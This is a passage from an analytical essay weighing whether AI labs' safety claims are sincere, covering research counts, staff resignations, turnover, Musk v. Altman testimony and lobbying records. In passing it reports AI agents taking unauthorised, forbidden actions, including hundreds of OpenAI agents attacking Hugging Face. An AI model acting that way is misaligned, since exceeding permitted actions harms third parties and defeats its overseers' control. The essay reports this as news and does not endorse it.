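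Ren and colleagues presented the study at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. Its strongest models are far behind today's, so the relationships it found may have changed. OpenAI reported that Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor but that its reasoning was harder to monitor, which suggests that a single step up in capability can improve one safety property and damage another.

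### What three labs published

Besides the benchmarks labs use to measure safety, their papers show which safety problems they choose to study. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and counted a paper if a company had published it on its own site or employed its first author. They assigned each of the 80 qualifying papers to one category after reading its title and abstract, and sometimes the whole paper.

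| Research area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | 3% |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
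| Model organisms (deliberately building misbehaving models to study) | 1 | 1% |
| Safety of many interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy | 0 | 0% |

The count leaves out research that the companies kept private or published in some other form. A company might keep a safety method private because it also makes models more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. It might also withhold detailed work on defences because attackers could use it.

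Delaney and colleagues therefore also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research, such as a better reputation with customers and recruits, help in complying with regulations, or more useful products. They left out the values of the people in charge because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of topics. They did note that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and that profit might come to matter more as the stakes grew.

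They identified three areas that had few or no papers and that they didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to study: model organisms, the safety of interacting systems, and safety by design. Together, these accounted for three of the 80 papers. They expected slow progress there unless governments, charities or universities funded the work.

Strauss and colleagues counted 1,178 papers, but they included reliability research and covered universities and more companies. A lab can therefore appear to produce a lot of safety research or only a little, depending on how the papers are counted.

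### Whether the lab would have done the work anyway

One test of a lab's safety research is whether a company with no interest in safety would have done it too. If it would have, the research is about equally likely whether or not the lab is sincere, so outsiders can learn almost nothing about the lab's motives from it.

The largest category in the table mostly fails this test. Its main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Any company selling a chatbot would want this, because it keeps the chatbot from insulting customers and makes it better at what they ask for. Robustness also has commercial value, because customers don't want a product that behaves strangely when given unusual input. Together, the two categories make up 41 of the 80 papers.

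This overstates the commercial share, because some work on human feedback has no immediate use in a product. In debate, for example, two AI systems criticise each other's arguments to help a person judge questions too hard to answer alone. According to Delaney and colleagues, debate is at too early a stage to help with the systems companies currently sell. A company interested only in this year's revenue would have little reason to pay for it.

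The main weakness of the test is that good safety work can also make money. Researchers developed learning from human feedback as a safety technique, and it later turned out to make products much more useful. Someone applying the test at the beginning might have counted the work as evidence of sincerity, and someone applying it now would dismiss it, though the researchers' original motives can't have changed. A lab that thinks safety and usefulness go together, as OpenAI says it does, should also expect much of its best safety research to be profitable. Research that fails the test is therefore not evidence of sincerity, but it isn't evidence of insincerity either.

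Research that passes the test is more informative. Building a deceptive model to see whether existing safeguards would catch it gives a lab nothing to sell and may bring it bad press. But a lab could publish one such paper for its reputation, so outsiders would learn more from how much of this work it does and whether it continues when money is short.

The empty category for interacting systems looks worse now that hundreds of OpenAI's agents have worked together to attack Hugging Face. A critic could reasonably suspect that the labs studied the problems that affected their chatbots and neglected one that didn't yet affect a product, but hindsight makes that suspicion look stronger than it is. Few products in 2024 relied on large groups of agents, so a researcher who cared only about safety might also have put the problem off. Google DeepMind had published research on how AI systems interact,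 though not specifically on making the interactions safe. The count also stops two years before the attack.

Publishing a safety method that makes models more useful can also mean giving up a commercial advantage. A company that cared only about its product would prefer to keep such a method private, so publishing it is some evidence of sincerity, even though the work fails the test. Keeping it private is harder to interpret, because the company might be protecting its profits or might sincerely believe that sharing the method would speed up a dangerous race.

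Outsiders could better separate commercial influence from honest judgement by comparing the labs with safety researchers who have nothing to sell. If nonprofit groups also devoted about 4% of their papers to the three areas that companies have least reason to study, the labs' neglect would probably reflect researchers' shared opinion of how promising or hard those problems are. If the nonprofits devoted 30%, commercial incentives would be a much better explanation, although some of the gap could still come from researchers choosing employers who share their interests. Delaney and colleagues counted only the companies' papers and did not try to judge how promising each area was, so their figures fit either explanation.

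## Dissent, resignations and the people who stay

Delaney and colleagues left the values of a lab's leaders out of their analysis, but employees have some evidence about those values. They hear what executives say in private, so they are almost the only people who could notice when it differs from what executives say in public. They also know whether a team's request for chips succeeded, whether managers set a launch date before testing ended, and which incidents the company did not disclose. But they see only part of the company, and someone who trains models may know little about how executives decide on releases.

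The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* says that people unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to complain first. Hirschman noticed that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses those who would have complained most effectively. AI safety researchers can leave easily because rival labs want to hire them. Departures, like selective hiring, can therefore make a lab more unanimous without changing anybody's mind.

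### OpenAI in 2024

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he had been disagreeing with its leaders about priorities, and that safety culture had taken a back seat to products. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, recalls these reasons and cautions against treating Ilya Sutskever's exit at about the same time as a resignation solely over safety. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike accused the leaders of caring too little about safety, not of lying about it, and reports that they turned down his team's requests for chips support him. He moved straight to a rival lab, so leaving may not have been much of a sacrifice, although he kept working on the same problem.

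Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a month earlier, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign its exit agreement. That May, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Alexander (2026) puts the equity Kokotajlo risked at $2 million in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then dropped the terms from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from them.

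OpenAI's retreat let Kokotajlo keep his shares, but he couldn't have known that would happen when he refused to sign. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed his own warning and much weaker evidence about what OpenAI's leaders believed. The clause itself is also weak evidence about their motives, since companies in many industries ask departing employees for similar promises. Its larger effect was to make other people's silence harder to interpret, because while it was in force, a former employee who said nothing might have been content or might have been protecting their savings.

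In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *A Right to Warn* argued that the labs knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems but had little obligation to share it, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were no help because they mostly protect people who report crimes. The signers asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and to tolerate public disclosure when internal channels failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was important, and already had an anonymous hotline. A 2025 California law protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks.

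### Leaving Anthropic in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In his letter, quoted by Global News, he wrote that the "world is in peril" from several interconnected crises, and that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He was proud of his work and wanted to study poetry. Landymore complained in *Doom and Gloom* that the letter had no specifics. Sharma explained in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and hadn't expected so many people to read it. Someone could write a letter like this on leaving a lab that was betraying its principles or one that was struggling to keep them, so outsiders can learn very little from it. VKTR also noted that other Anthropic researchers had recently left to start something new and that a safety researcher, Dylan Scandinaro,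 had joined OpenAI, moves that nobody would count as protests.

Jacob Coxon spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, before announcing his resignation on 8 September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported his charge that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they believed nobody else would behave as responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he had called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

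According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The value of those shares isn't public, but suppose he had been granted $8 million, vesting evenly every six months over four years. By waiting two more months, he could have collected $1 million and then published the same complaint. Someone who mainly wanted attention would probably have waited. Mills points out that most people who left earlier had worked for years and presumably kept their vested stock.

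Coxon still owned OpenAI shares, which complicates this. They gave him a financial interest in the company's success, but he criticised it at least as harshly as Anthropic. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that in November he called the shares "blood money", said he was keeping them because he liked money, and, after people mocked him online, promised to donate their value to AI safety organisations. A critic could fairly call this inconsistent, but it doesn't cancel the sacrifice he had already made in September, when he had no reason to expect millions of people to read his post.

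He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but that he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. Gizmodo remarked that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe. His resignation is therefore better evidence of where he thought the company was heading than of anything it had done.

Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement, explained why on 11 September. He believed AI companies were underinvesting in safety and that one of them could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. He was joining METR to evaluate risks from outside, and he wanted companies to report near-misses and their progress towards self-improving AI. In Hirschman's terms, Benton left to have a more effective voice. His worry about secrecy was plausible, since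 OpenAI's staff had noticed forbidden activity by its agents weeks before anyone outside did.

Neither company answered NPR's requests for comment, WYSO reported. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* cited Anthropic's recent statement that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Within days, both chief executives had called for slower development, a response that should be tested separately.

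### Employees who stay and speak

Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had written and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from present models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees at AI developers tended to be more concerned.

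TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quoted Marks as saying the companies continue because of "a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief that they are in a race". This is a rare case of a senior employee saying publicly that money is part of the reason. He didn't say how large a part, and he probably couldn't measure it.

Both men spoke against their own financial interests, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. After the sale in November, nearly all of its 5,300 employees were millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. A company wouldn't choose to advertise that it has no plan for controlling its product, even though a warning can advertise how powerful the product is.

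Marks said he was staying because he hoped his safety research would make extinction less likely. That is reasonable, but Hirschman saw a trap in this kind of reasoning. When an organisation's mistakes threaten everyone, including those who leave, a member may feel that resigning would let things get worse, and the feeling strengthens as the organisation deteriorates. Suppose a researcher thinks her presence reduces the chance of a disaster by a tenth. If the chance is 10%, staying removes one percentage point. If it rises to 50%, staying removes five, so every alarming discovery becomes a reason to stay. She could check her reasoning by writing down in advance what would make her leave, such as the company overruling her team on a release.

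Staying can also mean giving up money. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported Amodei's claim that several Anthropic employees had turned down Meta's offers, and that some wouldn't even talk to Zuckerberg. At least two engineers reportedly accepted. If Amodei's claim is true, those who refused probably valued something besides salary. But they also held shares in a company whose value was rising extremely fast, so turning down Meta may have been a good investment as well as a principled choice.

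Some people have also joined a lab after years of worrying about AI elsewhere. Carlsmith worked on large-scale risks at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy before moving to Anthropic. An outsider who counts only people who resign in protest will miss those who joined after considering the same dangers.

Many employees have complained without leaving. In July 2026 employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reported that by September it had more than 1,300 signatures, including those of senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Signing with a thousand colleagues is much safer than signing with 12, so each signature is weaker evidence of conviction than one on the 2024 letter. The letter's request is still informative, because it is close to the common limit that believers in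 the falling-behind argument should support.

Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Those incidents might have forced a pause even without those concerns. On 28 August OpenAI started training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

### How much turnover is normal

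How surprising a resignation is depends on how often people resign anyway. TechRepublic cited May 2025 research by the venture capital firm SignalFire on people the labs hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years later, Anthropic still employed 80% of its hires, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of this group a year and OpenAI about 18%.

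At about 11% a year, a company of 5,300 people would lose about 560 annually. A few resignations in protest are a tiny fraction of that. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic was much smaller when it hired the people SignalFire followed, and employees expecting a share sale have a good reason to stay until it happens. Such figures also depend on tracking careers from outside. TechRepublic noted that the two engineers who had reportedly left for Meta hadn't updated their public profiles, so a researcher relying on those profiles would have counted them as Anthropic employees.

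SignalFire's figures also cover whole companies, so a company could keep 80% of its staff while its safety team lost half its members. The best-known figure for a safety team comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained after several months of departures. At OpenAI's ordinary rate of departures, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a full year. If each person decided independently, the chance of losing 14 or more in that year would be about one in 3,000.

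Ordinary turnover is therefore a poor explanation if his numbers are right. But they are one critic's estimate and depend on who counts as working on AGI safety. People also follow managers they admire, so colleagues don't decide independently. OpenAI had just dissolved the team that Leike and Sutskever led, so some members may have left because their jobs had changed. Rivals were also recruiting hard. According to SignalFire, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the other way round. The departures are good evidence that working on long-term safety at OpenAI had become less attractive, which fits Leike's complaint. They don't show whether the leaders had stopped believing in the work or had let other projects crowd it out.

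A lab can also enlarge its safety staff by moving people into it. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in December Anthropic was transferring more than 100 employees, some of them senior, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They made up about 2% of the company, and Anthropic had already moved several dozen others. The number comes from Anthropic, and the categories include protecting its own trade secrets, which any company would want to do. With little effort, a lab could publish how many people work on each kind of safety research and how many of them leave each year, which would settle much of this dispute.

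### What silence shows

One participant in the argument over Anthropic's fellows programme said that true believers would have quit and denounced any deliberate safetywashing. The strength of this claim depends on how many people would know and how likely each would be to talk. Suppose 20 people knew of a deception and each had a 20% chance of exposing it within a year. The chance that all of them kept quiet would be only about 1%, so silence would be strong evidence that there was no deception. If each had a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance of silence would be 36%. If a contract cut each person's chance to 1%, the chance of silence would be 82%, and outsiders could infer almost nothing from it.

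An opponent answered that some people who had worked closely with Anthropic would criticise it if they hadn't signed agreements forbidding them to. That is hearsay, and outsiders cannot check it. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements had contained such clauses and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. A cautious person might not rely on that promise. Still, silence has been somewhat better evidence since both companies backed down in 2024.

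Several researchers have now resigned and publicly criticised their employers, and none of the best-known ones has claimed that the leaders secretly think AI is harmless. Coxon wrote that many executives soften their language for the press, and that he heard "the same people express fear privately". If talk of danger were a sales technique, the leaders would presumably sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon's account is some of the best evidence against that kind of strategic justification, but it comes from one person, and Hubinger and Marks, who supported him, belong to the same small professional community.

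Outsiders can learn little about motivated belief from whether employees stay silent or blow the whistle, because when people sincerely hold a convenient view, there is no secret for anyone to expose.

### Believing an argument and being right about it

A dissenter who says that colleagues don't believe the company's argument is giving evidence about their colleagues' sincerity, while one who says that colleagues believe it and are wrong accepts their sincerity and disputes the argument. Newspapers often report both as insiders turning against the lab.

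Kokotajlo and Leike mostly complained about trust and priorities. Page Hedley's recollection of OpenAI's early years is closer to a charge of indifference. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of Hedley, whom Amodei hired there in 2017 as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested a coalition of labs to avert an arms race, and recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise money and win. The recollection may be accurate, but it is one side's memory of an office dispute, and Brockman could also have cared about avoiding an arms race. Coxon's remark about OpenAI employees who hadn't absorbed the stakes is a milder version of the same charge.

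Most dissenters say Anthropic is mistaken, and so do some outside critics. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking their fears, and cited the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried. Shapira still called the company's mission hypocritical, because a careful company that builds AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. He could be right about this effect even if every employee is sincere.

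Alexander defends the leaders' sincerity by pointing out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. He therefore didn't adopt his fear of AI to sell a product. The record is less helpful for judging whether he sincerely believes that building AI first is the right response. When asked in 2017 about an arms race between AI developers, Amodei said he hoped to get them to cooperate. His company made its case for competing at the frontier later, when he was already running it. He may have changed his mind because cooperation had failed, but his earlier statements aren't evidence that he held the newer view before he had a stake in it.

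Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic around the time of Coxon's resignation, published an open letter to former colleagues on 1 December. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report based on Business Insider's, he praised Anthropic's research, its work on regulation and its sacrifices for safety, but left partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic's existence made the world better. His central criticism was that Anthropic pushes the frontier because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, which gives the whole institution an incentive to think badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI.

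That is almost a definition of motivated belief, and the falling-behind argument depends on the belief, because Anthropic would have less reason to race if OpenAI turned out to be fairly responsible. Coxon had told Axios something similar in September, saying that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing ahead. A former employee quoted by The Week said many at Anthropic thought that acquiring more power was the responsible thing for the company to do, because they believed they were building AI for everyone's benefit.

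A defender can reply that the distrust has good grounds. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it neglected safety, and many later hires also came from there. They know more about OpenAI than most outsiders do. But people who leave a company unhappy are likely to judge it harshly for years, so Anthropic probably also has an unusually low opinion of its main rival.

Zarkesh's change of mind is the closest thing in the public record to a test. While he worked at Anthropic, whose culture he had described as a hive mind, he was frightened by OpenAI's attitude to some risks. After leaving, he talked to hundreds of people in AI and the media and decided he had been too prejudiced against Altman. His earlier distrust could have been motivated or reasoned, because his surroundings and interests had changed, but the conversations had also given him new information.

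## Internal records and testimony under oath

Outsiders know about Zarkesh's change of mind only because he chose to describe it. Lawsuits, leaks and freedom-of-information requests sometimes reveal memos, diaries and messages to colleagues that their writers never meant to share. If someone uses a safety argument strategically, their real belief is most likely to appear in private writing.

A private admission would therefore be the most direct evidence of strategic justification. As an invented example, suppose investigators read all of a lab leader's messages. If she doesn't believe her public argument, they have a 50% chance of finding a message in which she admits it. If she does believe it, they have a 5% chance of finding something that looks like an admission, perhaps a bad joke. If each of the three hypotheses starts at one third, finding an apparent admission raises the probability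 of strategic justification to 83%, and finding nothing lowers it to 21%.

Earnest memos don't help investigators tell reasoned belief from motivated belief, because someone who has talked himself into a convenient view writes the same memos as someone who reached it carefully. But internal records can sometimes show the order of events, which mattered in the experiments on bargainers and advisers. They might show that executives set a launch date before asking whether the launch was safe, or that they sent back an unwelcome analysis three times but accepted a welcome one on first reading. Either would suggest that the executives were reasoning towards the answer they wanted.

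### Cigarettes and the climate

In January 1954 several American cigarette companies published newspaper advertisements saying they believed their products were not injurious to health. A year earlier, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had surveyed the research for the company and reported that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

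The public could make these comparisons only after a paralegal leaked Brown & Williamson's files and American states sued the industry, forcing it to release millions of pages. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades. The Justice Department had investigated the seven executives for perjury but never charged them. Each had testified only about his own beliefs, and a lawyer's memo from 31 years earlier doesn't prove what a later chief executive thought. The documents were much better evidence about the companies than about any one person who worked there.

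*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compares the known warming forecasts that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists expected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. Their average skill score was 72%, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Yet in 1999 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed such projections as the product of unproven models or speculation.

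Raymond may sincerely have distrusted his own scientists, in which case his belief was motivated. Supran and his colleagues could still show that the company had good forecasts and told the public that nobody did. They could do this because the scientists had written down numbers that could be checked against events. The equivalent for an AI lab would be an internal estimate of, say, how much a six-month pause would raise the risk of a sudden jump in capability, which could be compared with what its executives told legislators. No such estimate has become public.

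The tobacco comparison also fits the labs badly in one respect. Tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, whereas lab leaders warn about theirs, and Coxon reported that they sounded more frightened in private. If the labs are hiding something similar, it is more likely to be doubt that deploying AI makes it safer.

### What *Musk v. Altman* put on record

The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026 exposed more of a frontier lab's private records than any earlier event. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying its charitable mission by building a profit-making company. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, reported that the evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's personal diaries.

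Safety was not the legal question in *Musk v. Altman*, so evidence about it came out mainly as evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders told the truth. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4* reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, barred the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness, from discussing human extinction. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she said. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, protested, she remarked that Musk was developing the same technology.

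The most specific allegation came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and concerned the internal board that reviewed the safety of new models before release. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". If she was right, Altman misled a senior colleague about a safety procedure to get a model out sooner. The case for iterative deployment relies on such reviews because they let a lab apply what it learned from one model before releasing the next.

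Apparently referring to the same episode, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, noted that Schizer was assuming the allegation was true and that Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

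Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that it was hearing about other people at the company copying his dishonesty. Helen Toner, another former director, also testified to concerns about his truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. A third, Shivon Zilis, said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without communicating with it, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). This fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI takes each step deliberately, although the company had regarded ChatGPT as a minor research preview and may not have thought it worth raising with the directors.

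Rosie Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that OpenAI had closed both her team and the Superalignment team. The company offered their members the chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her continue the work, and she left. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial products needed enormous computing power but said the mission didn't necessarily need it. She also thought xAI, Musk's AI company, was probably worse on safety.

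Axios reported that Altman defended the for-profit company as the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. So he and Campbell disagreed about whether a safety mission requires a lab to build at the frontier. The same question divides Anthropic from its critics, and a court can't settle it by finding out who lied.

Altman gave short answers about his honesty. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he replied "I believe so" when Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy. When Molo said that business associates had called him a liar, he replied that he had heard people say that, according to the same article. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying". Gold and Delouya wrote in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that he answered much of the rest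 by asking Molo to direct him to specific testimony or saying he was unaware of the accusations.

Altman also testified about his finances, which could influence what he believes. He said he owned no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through the start-up incubator Y Combinator, so his direct financial interest in its success is smaller than that of most chief executives. But Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman does have a stake, including the chip firm Cerebras and the fusion firm Helion. Status and power can also give people a reason to want a company to succeed.

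Brockman's diary comes closest to recording a gap between private thought and public statement. In an entry from late 2017, which became public before the trial, he wrote that he didn't want to say the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because the statement would have been a lie if they converted the nonprofit a few months later. Musk's side treated this as proof of a plan to deceive. A defender can point out that Brockman was worried about lying. The entry concerns OpenAI's legal form and doesn't show whether he believed that releasing AI made it safer.

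On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the mission. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that California allows three years for claims about charitable trusts and two for claims of unjust enrichment, and the jurors took less than two hours to decide that both periods had expired. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once, and CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Musk planned to appeal. The verdict supports neither OpenAI's lawyer, who said the company had been faithful to its mission, nor Musk, who said that nobody who followed the case could doubt his claim.

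### The documents behind the *New Yorker* investigation

A few weeks before the trial, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in the *New Yorker*. It drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and other material for the board in 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the reporters' caution that neither man's collection contained a smoking gun, and that someone might shrug at each incident alone. Altman gave the reporters numerous interviews (Daring Fireball, *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man*, 2026), so the article includes his replies, though he often said that he didn't remember.

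OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the reporters that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's total. That is low even if OpenAI had meant to spread the 20% over four years. Jan Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". He complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

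If Murati meant that the leaders had known this when they announced the pledge, it was a strategic statement, and a serious one, since researchers chose their jobs because of it. She could also have meant that they hadn't worked out the cost in July 2023 and realised it only later. People who make a generous promise without checking whether they can keep it are careless or self-deceived, but they aren't lying. An email from the weeks before the announcement with an estimate of the cost would settle whether the leaders knew. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

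A second episode concerns the clause in OpenAI's charter that commits it to stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. During negotiations with Microsoft in 2019, Amodei, then at OpenAI, made preserving this clause his top safety demand, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. The reporters write that Altman denied the provision existed, and that Amodei read it aloud to him and then made another colleague confirm it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

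In his 2023 essay on AGI, Altman cited the charter's clause as a sign of OpenAI's good intentions. If Amodei's account is right, the company had by then given another firm a veto over mergers, one of the main ways to carry out the clause. OpenAI could also have assisted a rival without merging, by sharing research or no longer competing, but readers of the essay would have wanted to know about the veto. A gap between a public promise and a private contract is easier to establish than one between public and private beliefs, because outsiders can read a contract without guessing what anyone thought.

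The investigation also describes an early version of the falling-behind argument. In the summer of 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China was running an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project", and argued that OpenAI could keep up only if the government gave it billions. When they asked for evidence, he said he had "heard things". He promised one official he would follow up with evidence but never did. Altman says he doesn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way.

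This is the strongest example in the record of somebody taking a safety argument further than he could support, and money was at stake. It doesn't prove that he was lying, because people repeat rumours they believe, and intelligence officials would be an odd audience for an invented claim about China. But someone with a reasoned belief would have tried to find out whether the claim was true, so strategic or motivated reasoning is more likely here than careful reasoning.

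In the same period, OpenAI executives discussed what staff called the "countries plan", which was to get nations to compete to fund the company. Jack Clark, then its policy director, recalled that Brockman wanted to create a prisoner's dilemma in which declining to pay would feel dangerous. Brockman says he wasn't serious, but the reporters cite documents from the time and several participants who thought the executives were serious. OpenAI dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, the policy adviser who had proposed a coalition of labs instead, believed that the prospect of losing staff had always mattered more to Altman than the prospect of a war between great powers. Hedley was guessing at Altman's reasons, but outsiders can at least conclude from the outcome that safety-minded employees had real influence while they were willing to leave.

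### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Lobbying records are useful because a company has to tell officials what it actually wants. In June 2023 *TIME* reported on OpenAI's lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, using documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. A high-risk classification would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the law did not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default, though it imposed other duties on the developers of such models.

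*TIME* contrasted this with Altman's testimony in May 2023, when he urged American senators to license the most powerful models. The two positions are compatible, because Altman wanted strict rules for systems far more capable than GPT-3, which was weak by later standards. OpenAI also told *TIME* that it had sent its comments at the request of European policymakers, and it wrote them eight months before Altman spoke to the Senate. The documents show that OpenAI preferred lighter rules for the products it was selling than for products that didn't exist yet. Most companies would prefer this, and so would someone who sincerely thought the danger lay in future systems.

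The *New Yorker*'s charge is harder to answer because it concerns bills much closer to Altman's own proposals. The magazine describes him calling for regulation in public while OpenAI quietly lobbied against bills with largely the same provisions. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how each bill differed from what he had asked for and what OpenAI offered instead. A bill can include the right idea and still be badly drafted, but a company that wants regulation would suggest better wording for a licensing bill it objects to, rather than object to every bill.

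### Who chose the documents, and who remembers

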